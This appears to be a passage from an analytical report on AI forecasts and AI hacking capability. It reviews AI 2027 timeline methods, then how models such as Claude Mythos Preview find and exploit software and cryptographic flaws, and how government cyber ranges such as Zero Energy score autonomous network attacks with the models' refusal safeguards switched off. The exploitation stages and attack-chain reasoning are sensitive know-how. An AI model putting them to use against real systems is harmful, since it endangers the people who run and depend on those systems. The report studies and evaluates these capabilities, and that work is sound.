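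The group still defends superexponential growth, and Lifland now thinks he should have given it a probability above 45%. He argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, since METR measures length by how long people take. A time horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so growth must become faster than exponential before such an AI exists. He also argues that long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that does these things well on a two-year project can probably do them on a four-year project.

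The group responds to the nanosecond test by arguing that a much less capable AI should also start with a much longer doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, lowering the starting horizon should shift the whole curve later. This is reasonable, but the forecast still depends heavily on how much easier each doubling gets. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the superexponential curve would reach Lifland's target in mid-2029 instead of spring 2028.

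Lifland's own intuitions gave different estimates of how much less time each doubling takes than the one before. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied about 7%, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%.

titotal's objection that several curves fit the same past still applies to METR's newer results. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. This fits the superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because doublings on that curve would average 3.6 months between March 2025 and November 2026. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months fits just as well. From the same starting point, the superexponential curve reaches Lifland's ten-year target in spring 2028, while the constant rate reaches it in early 2030.

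They also disagreed about whether such a model should influence anyone's decisions. titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on it, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school must assume something about when AI will transform work, even if she never puts a number on it. His argument supports making forecasts, but it is a poor reason to trust this model's date, which moved back by more than two years from corrections alone.

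### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

FutureSearch used the same method but forecast a later date because it expected the step from RE-Bench to real work to take longer. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz writes that his company disagreed most with Lifland and Jurkovic about AI working without tests. Developers train models on tasks where people or programs can judge the result. If a project takes a person six months, Schwarz argues, researchers may need about that long to produce training examples or check the model's attempts.

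He also thought that changing 20,000 lines of a 500,000-line program was a different kind of task from making small changes, so nobody could confidently extrapolate from one to the other. Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate that the price of a given number of tokens was falling about 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected about 10-fold. FutureSearch thought the largest problem the others might have overlooked was communication among agents. Even if people choose the research direction, a team of agents must decide which approach to try, which agent does each part and how to combine the results.

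FutureSearch then added about a year to allow for government intervention, setbacks at companies or companies having other priorities. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) reports that only Anthropic seemed to be focused on speeding up its own research with coding agents. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products, and Meta and xAI were working on AI companions.

Its argument about working without tests has held up best. Greenblatt's agents did months of useful work where they could check their own progress, but only days' worth on research that required good ideas. The argument about commercial priorities has held up worse, because coding agents became a large business, which gave companies a commercial reason to improve them. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early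 February, nine months after its release.

In April 2026 Schwarz moved his own forecast from 2032 to 2031. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) says this was mostly because events had begun to resemble the scenario. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become very capable at hacking as a by-product of better coding, as the scenario's fictional model does. He still thought research delays, commercial distractions and government friction were real, but was less sure they would slow development much.

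### The revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both of the group's methods with one simulation. It is based on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model estimates how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows. Growth slows if companies can't get enough chips, money or researchers, and speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

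The same model also simulates what happens after coding is automated, which depends on how well AI can choose experiments and interpret their results.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for AI that matches top experts | 2030, for a superhuman coder | First published forecast |
| December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The model assumes a smaller research speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated |
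| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected, and coding agents became much more useful |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and a comparison of events with *AI 2027* |

The medians from December 2025 onward are for the Automated Coder. The figures for the December model are the authors' forecasts from before the April update. Lifland's first published figure had been mid-2032.

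Most of the December shift to later dates came from correcting the forecasters' reasoning rather than from slow progress in AI. The old model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while the new one gave 2032. Lifland's own median moved much less because he had never fully trusted the old model and had already added two years to its result.

The change in April 2026 came mostly from new evidence. After METR revised its tasks and tested newer models, Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That threefold reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time.

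The target is still a weak point of the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The forecast also still depends on the shape of the curve. When one reader set the December model to simple exponential growth, the Automated Coder didn't arrive until 2042.

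The August forecasts have wide ranges. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, who joined them as a forecaster, has a median of January 2029 and a range up to 2050. All three now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a government-imposed slowdown would not prove their forecasts wrong.

Lifland's median went from 2030 to 2032 and back within 16 months, and for a milestone he considers somewhat easier. Reversals this large show that a single quarter's median is weak evidence of the actual date, even though forecasters should update on new evidence. The group shortened its forecasts again in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that even a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make the best human researchers unnecessary, would probably arrive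 in 2027.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* makes predictions for particular dates, so its authors can compare its pace with what happened. They give each prediction a pace multiplier, which is the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario has the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the multiplier is 2/6, or about 33%.

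AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors thought that what AI can do was more informative than how many chips companies have, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gives between 58% and 66%.

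The individual results varied widely:

- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Compared with the faulty graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had publicized, it grew at 66%.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario had it rise from 72% to 85%. This miss is weaker evidence of slow progress than it seems, because many of the benchmark's problems were faulty.
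- AI sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the authors now think they had overestimated how much it helped at the start.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. It no longer counted some old predictions, including the ones about benchmarks in mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from comparing different sets of predictions. AI 2027's description of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had fitted events well, but its description of mid-2026 fitted badly. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure against AI hackers.

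The multiplier can also be used to forecast the superhuman coder, which appears in the scenario 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 75% it would arrive in November 2027, and at 90% in about June 2027. For the weaker Automated Coder, Lifland and colleagues give mid-2027 at 75%.

This calculation assumes that reality will stay the same fraction behind the scenario, which is doubtful. In the scenario, progress accelerates in 2027 because AI takes over more of the research. Reality could fall further behind at that point if AI helps less than expected, or catch up if it helps more. The February grading found that slower growth in computing power and staff could delay full automation of coding from late 2027 to mid-2028.

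### Extrapolating coding uplift

The method that Lifland and colleagues now prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, and an uplift of 2 means that engineers finish the same coding work in half the time. The simplest version of the method assumes that the gain, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is now *u*, the gain doubles every *D* months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, then the time remaining is

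*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the target would be reached in May 2028.

The target is as high as 20, even though the AI only has to be more useful than the engineers, because it can't replace them until it can do every kind of coding task they do, including those hardest for AI. By then, it will probably do most of the others far faster than a person. The full model gives a median of 32. Kokotajlo used a lower figure because a company might let AI do some tasks less efficiently than people would.

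Changing one estimate at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Estimate changed | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.2 instead of 2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4 instead of 2 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months instead of 5 | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months instead of 5 | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |
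| Target 10 instead of 20 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Target 32 instead of 20 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The target has the least effect on the forecast date, since doubling it adds only about five months. This is an advantage over the time-horizon method, where Lifland's and Jurkovic's targets differed by a factor of 80. The date depends most on the doubling time, because any error in it affects every remaining doubling. Errors can also combine, so that a present uplift of 1.2 and a gain that doubles every 10 months, for example, would put the date in early 2032.

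The evidence for both of these estimates is poor. Kokotajlo took 1.04, the result of METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift. That trial probably underestimated uplift. At the other extreme, Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, which would imply a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement based on all of these figures.

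The authors base the doubling time mostly on surveys at Anthropic, in which estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, meaning the uplift above 1, rose 12-fold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. They lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

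Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The authors reply that this wouldn't explain the increase unless the exaggeration had grown too. They are right, but the calculation is very sensitive to the first survey, because uplift was close to 1 then. If the true uplift had started at 1.5 instead of 1.25, the gain (uplift minus 1) would have risen sixfold instead of 12-fold. In METR's first trial, AI slowed the developers down, so the gain was negative and a doubling time can't be calculated from it.

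The group also extrapolated revenue, guessing how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and estimating when revenue will reach that level. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the leading models currently gain about 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

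With Kokotajlo's estimates, the full model gives nearly the same date whether it uses time horizons, uplift or revenue. He takes this as some reason for more confidence, but it is weak evidence because he chose the main inputs to all three himself, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. If the methods were independent, they should also give similar dates with other people's estimates. Lifland's median is more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, partly because he expects problems that the model leaves out, such as a shortage of good training data.

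The uplift forecast could be tested within a year. Kokotajlo's figures put coding uplift at about 2.7 by December 2026 and 6.3 by August 2027. At 6.3, an engineer would do a week's coding in less than a day. Even a rough experiment could detect a change that large, if METR or somebody else can find developers willing to work without AI.

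## Finding software vulnerabilities

The case for superhuman AI in hacking is strongest for finding vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model so good at finding them. Vulnerabilities are easier to check than the quality of a program, because anyone who claims to have found one can usually prove it by making the program misbehave. Tests miss much of what makes a program good, which is one reason forecasters disagree about when AI will replace programmers.

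### From a suspicion to a working exploit

Suppose that a program for viewing photos reserves memory for rows of up to 10,000 pixels, because its author never expected a wider photo. An AI agent would work through these stages:

1. **Suspicion.** The agent reads the code and notices that nothing stops a wider photo from overflowing the reserved memory.
2. **Confirmation.** It makes such a photo and opens it in the program. Software that monitors memory stops the program at the first forbidden access and reports the error.
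3. **Exploitation.** The agent tries to turn the error into something an attacker could use, such as access to a private file. Testers can hide a random password on the test machine and check whether the agent returns it.
4. **Repair.** The agent changes the code. A test program checks that the photo no longer causes the error and that everything else still works.

A wrong suspicion does little harm, because when the agent tests it at the next stage, nothing happens. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that memory monitors perfectly separate real errors from imagined ones. Anthropic reported 112 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

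Some vulnerabilities are harder to check. If a shop's website shows customers one another's invoices, nothing crashes, and only someone who knows invoices are private would call it a flaw. A memory monitor also can't show whether a real error is serious. Much of the disagreement about AI's results is about how serious the errors are.

### The record up to 2025

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and teams built systems to look for them. *SoK* (2026) calls it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind. In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws (37% of the total) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). A year later, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted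 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The average patch took 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but this isn't the cost of finding a flaw, because patches and correct assessments of bug reports also counted as successes, and several teams could succeed at the same task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' total spending on computing at $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. That would pay for 50 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. No human team attempted the same challenges, so the contest shows how fast the systems improved but not how they compared with people. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists later found 83 real flaws in a paid hunt that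 ended in March 2026.

In late 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google's security researchers built with DeepMind, found a previously unknown memory flaw in the database software SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. By August 2025, Google had announced 20 flaws found by Big Sleep. A person checked each report before Google sent it, but the agent found and reproduced every flaw by itself.

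Also in 2025, an AI system from the start-up XBOW ranked first in the United States on HackerOne, a website where companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The ranking rewards volume as well as severity, so a system that sends a thousand reports can overtake an expert who finds a few serious flaws. XBOW's staff also reviewed the reports before sending them. The result therefore doesn't establish that AI was the country's best hacker, although newspapers interpreted it that way.

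### Cybench and CyberGym

Researchers have mostly measured hacking ability in two ways. One uses capture-the-flag contests, in which contestants break into practice targets to read hidden text, called the flag. Cybench, which Stanford researchers released in 2024, contains 40 tasks from four such contests. The fastest human team on each task took between two minutes and almost 25 hours. At first, models working without hints solved only tasks that the fastest team had finished within 11 minutes. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 100%, according to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos can exploit decades-old vulnerabilities*. Surveys have asked forecasters to predict Cybench scores, but the benchmark can no longer measure further progress.

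CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at Berkeley released in 2025, tests models on 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 real programs. A model gets the old code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the error in the old version but not in the repaired one. The best agent at release solved about 12%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, which left little room for the benchmark to measure further improvement.

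CyberGym tests whether a model can confirm a flaw more than whether it can find one, because it gives the model a description of what to look for. The flaws and their fixes are also public, so a model may remember them from training. Carlini and colleagues give this as a main reason for turning to previously unknown vulnerabilities, which a model can't have memorised. Finding these also lets developers fix them.

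### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic put a program and its source code on a machine without internet access and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability, using a prompt about a paragraph long. Many copies of a model searching the same program tend to find the same flaw. Anthropic therefore had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then assigned copies to different files, starting with the highest-rated. Another copy reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones.

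Anthropic announced that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic ran the search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other flaws. The run that found the oldest one cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

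The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. Security researchers had tested FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated video files, and people had reviewed the code, but no one had noticed the flaw. It wasn't critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in exploitation:

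| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Milder crashes in about 1,000 open-source projects | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete control over a program in those projects | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym score | 67% | 83% |

Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox flaws used in this test but could rarely exploit them. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and have a working one the next morning. The model still failed sometimes. For example, it found a memory flaw in a program that isolates cloud customers from one another but couldn't produce a working exploit for it.

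This ability to turn a flaw into a complete exploit was what worried Anthropic most, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The company limited access through Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers search their own software. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds. By then, Anthropic was offering models with reduced safeguards to additional vetted security teams.

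### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most software flaws are mistakes by programmers, and some survive because nobody has read the code closely. Weaknesses in cryptography can lie in the mathematics itself, which specialists study for years, so finding one is better evidence of an AI's originality.

In July 2026 Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review and that the model worked for about 60 hours, largely on its own. For the smallest test version, it reduced the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the method from the US government's standards process. The model also found an attack that weakened a reduced version of AES,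 the most widely used encryption standard of its type. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, each attack cost roughly $100,000, and people mainly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and checked the results.

Google DeepMind's agents had more expert help with their November results on RSA. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a key. The agents studied the old 1024-bit version, whose keys have just over 300 digits. DeepMind researchers led the work together with two specialists, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) describes two findings:

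- **Forged signatures.** Many systems add fixed data to a message before signing it, to make forgery harder. The agents found that this protects less than experts had assumed when an attacker can choose much of what the system signs. In a simulation, their program needed 3.5 times less computing time than an earlier academic attack. In a harder case, the team estimated an improvement of about 1,600 times over the best previous method, but didn't measure it.
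- **Many keys at once.** A new method cuts the average cost of each additional key by a factor of about 30, compared with earlier ways of breaking keys in bulk.

Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more, which modern systems nearly always use, remain secure. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli says major advances of this kind have usually taken years or decades. But two leading specialists guided the work, so the result is little evidence of what the agents could have found alone.

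On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced a more serious discovery. Their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies gave no details. Three US agencies had warned of the discoveries three days earlier, but said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027.

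Outsiders can't judge how original this work was or how much humans contributed, but they don't have to rely entirely on the companies to know whether it is real. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the discovery is new and valid.

### Volume, cost and severity compared with experts

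No individual expert could match Glasswing's volume of findings. Comparing the project with the whole field is harder because the result depends on what one counts. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. By 9 November, 442 entries credited Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. That implies a total between 80,000 and 100,000, fewer than the 129,000 flaws Glasswing says it has verified. Both figures can be right, because companies often repair flaws in their own products without publishing an entry, and many entries don't name the AI that found the flaw.

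AI is also cheap. The $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD would pay an expert $100 an hour for 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. One expert is unlikely to find several dozen flaws in that time in a system that specialists have examined for decades, though nobody seems to have run that comparison. But the $20,000 covers only the search. Anthropic also paid security professionals to check reports before sending them to developers, who then had to write the fixes.

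Those professionals reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level of it in 98%. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview can tell a serious flaw from a minor one. It would be stronger if the reviewers hadn't seen the model's ratings before giving their own, but Carlini and colleagues don't say whether they had.

VulnCheck points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This is weak evidence about whether the flaws were dangerous, because attackers never use most published vulnerabilities and Glasswing aims to repair flaws before attackers can use them.

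### False reports and missing repairs

Estimates of how many reports are false differ widely. Anthropic's figure for the share of reviewed findings that are real rose from 90.8% to 94.2%, according to VulnCheck. But the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's scanner.

Part of the difference probably comes from different definitions of a "real" finding. A real memory error is not a vulnerability if, for instance, an attacker has no way to trigger it. A developer may then fix it as an ordinary bug or leave it alone. If the curl team spent two hours on each of the 34 reports, it spent 68 hours in total, or about four and a half hours for each of the 15 vulnerabilities. That would be time well spent for a company, but it is a heavy burden for volunteers.

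VulnCheck doubts the 94.2% figure because Anthropic has marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. The duplicates are a weak objection because a flaw that somebody has already reported is still real, though it shouldn't count as a new discovery. The withdrawn findings matter more, but they make up only about 1% of the total.

The strongest criticism of Anthropic's Project Glasswing is that few of the flaws it finds are fixed. In early November, Anthropic's public list contained 37,966 findings in open-source software, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Garrity (2026), who follows the project for VulnCheck, had counted 202 fixes in September, so the list gained 15 fixes while it grew by almost 12,000 findings. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had earlier found it strange that developers had patched almost none of the flaws.

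The share of repairs looks much higher among flaws that developers knew about. By the spring, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source developers, who had patched 75, or 14%, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Some developers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but notes that the list covers only open-source projects, so it omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own software. Mozilla employs staff to make such repairs, and devtake reports that a single version of Firefox included fixes for 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview.

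The backlog is therefore mostly evidence of a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, and only weak evidence that the reported flaws aren't real. But it makes Anthropic's totals harder to trust, because a repair by the software's own developers is one of the best confirmations that a flaw mattered.

### Whether people simply hadn't looked

One sceptical explanation is that the old flaws went unnoticed because nobody had looked carefully enough. An expert might have found the OpenBSD flaw within days if someone had paid her to read that file. On this view, the AI searches more persistently than experts but is no more skilled.

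Carlini and colleagues partly answer this by choosing software that people had already examined heavily, where they argue nearly all the trivial flaws are gone. The HAWK result is harder to explain by neglect, since experts had spent two years looking for weaknesses in HAWK. But heavy testing of a program doesn't mean that an expert has read every file, and neglect probably explains many of the thousands of other findings. A fair test would give specialists and an AI the same unfamiliar files and the same budget, then compare what they found.

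AI developers also choose which results to publish. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their post, Anthropic could describe less than 1% of its findings, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. To limit later rewriting, the company published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports. Once a flaw is repaired and Anthropic releases the report, anyone can check it against the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, but it doesn't show how many failed searches or useless reports the company left out.

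Schneier objects to this secrecy and denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's comparisons don't refute him, because they involve only its own models. The most dramatic comparison, 181 Firefox exploits against 2, also measures how well the models exploited flaws that an older model had already found. Mythos Preview may have been far ahead at exploiting vulnerabilities but only modestly ahead at finding them.

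### Steinhardt's argument from scale

In 2023, Steinhardt expected that hacking would improve along with coding and that models could search code more thoroughly than people. Both expectations have held up well for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't specifically train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, and attributes its ability to do so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Many copies of the model each read a different part of a program, much as Steinhardt had imagined.

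Running many copies of a model explains AI's success at finding vulnerabilities better than its success at exploiting them. Anthropic could run as many copies of Opus 4.6 as it liked, yet several hundred attempts to exploit the Firefox flaws produced only two exploits. If the newer model produced its 181 exploits in about the same number of attempts, Opus 4.6 would have needed roughly 90 times as many to match it. Many of those exploits would probably have been repeated successes on the easiest flaws.

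AI is now almost certainly better than the median security professional at finding memory flaws when it has the source code, and it can find more of them for the same money than any individual. It is less certain whether AI finds flaws that the best specialists would miss after a long search, although the cryptographic results suggest that it sometimes does. There is much less evidence about its ability to find flaws that can't be recognized without knowing what a program is supposed to allow.

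Finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them, which favours attackers who can get a comparable model. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can search new code for flaws before releasing it, but warn that attackers could have the advantage in the meantime.

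## Carrying out complete cyberattacks

Stealing a company's research can take dozens of steps, each depending on the last, while the company's security staff look for signs of an intruder. Finding a vulnerability completes only one of those steps. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level single tasks but completed a simulated attack on a whole network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

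A small gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that nearly always fails to complete an attack into one that usually succeeds. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same chance of getting through each one. At 90% per step, it completes 3% of its attacks (0.9³²), and at 99% it completes 72%. A model that completes 30% of its attacks has a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and it would need only 98.4% to complete 60%. This calculation is simplified, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one that failed.

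### How a cyber range is scored

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes ranges in which experts arrange machines and vulnerabilities into a chain of steps. A model starts with access to part of the network and works without help until it reaches the end or runs out of tokens. AISI measures the average number of steps the model completes over about ten runs, and how many of those runs reach the end.

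Judging a model requires both the average number of steps it completes and the share of runs it finishes. On a 32-step attack, a model that stops after step 16 in every run and a model that finishes half its runs and completes no steps in the rest would both average 16 steps, but only the second would ever achieve the attacker's goal.

The range AISI has used most, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines in four sections of a company network. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI thinks recent models would do better with more. In April, Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the other seven runs averaged about 18.

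| Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
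| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's first result on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, but AISI later reported that result as 3.

A model that completes 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the small differences among the first six rows can't establish a precise ranking. The average number of steps completed sometimes separates models better. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI and reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

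### Zero Energy

The builders of The Last Ones put in a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved a newer range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, although its builders had put in no such route. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

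GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. For the first time, AISI saw models in its ranges do original security research. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

The conditions helped the models in some ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that they can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from the internet. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately.

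The lack of internet access held the models back, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt but might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The testing company Irregular had found in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that this model could solve 7 of 11 long attack scenarios.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. When the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network, only Claude Mythos completed the attack at first. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap program for directing the models then closed the gap. A forecast based on how models perform with simple software may therefore predict too late a date, even if it is right about the models.

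### The comparison with human attackers

Some news coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months it took to build Zero Energy. As Thesis9 points out, that compares solving a test with building it. Nobody seems to have published results for human attackers on the same network.

GPT-6.2 Astra is still almost certainly cheaper than a professional at this task. At $100 an hour, $168 buys less than two hours of an expert's work, and AISI estimates that even the weakly defended Last Ones takes an expert 20 hours. The model is probably also better than the median professional, since many security specialists never do original research, but this is a guess because nobody has tested them. There is no comparable evidence about the best human teams.

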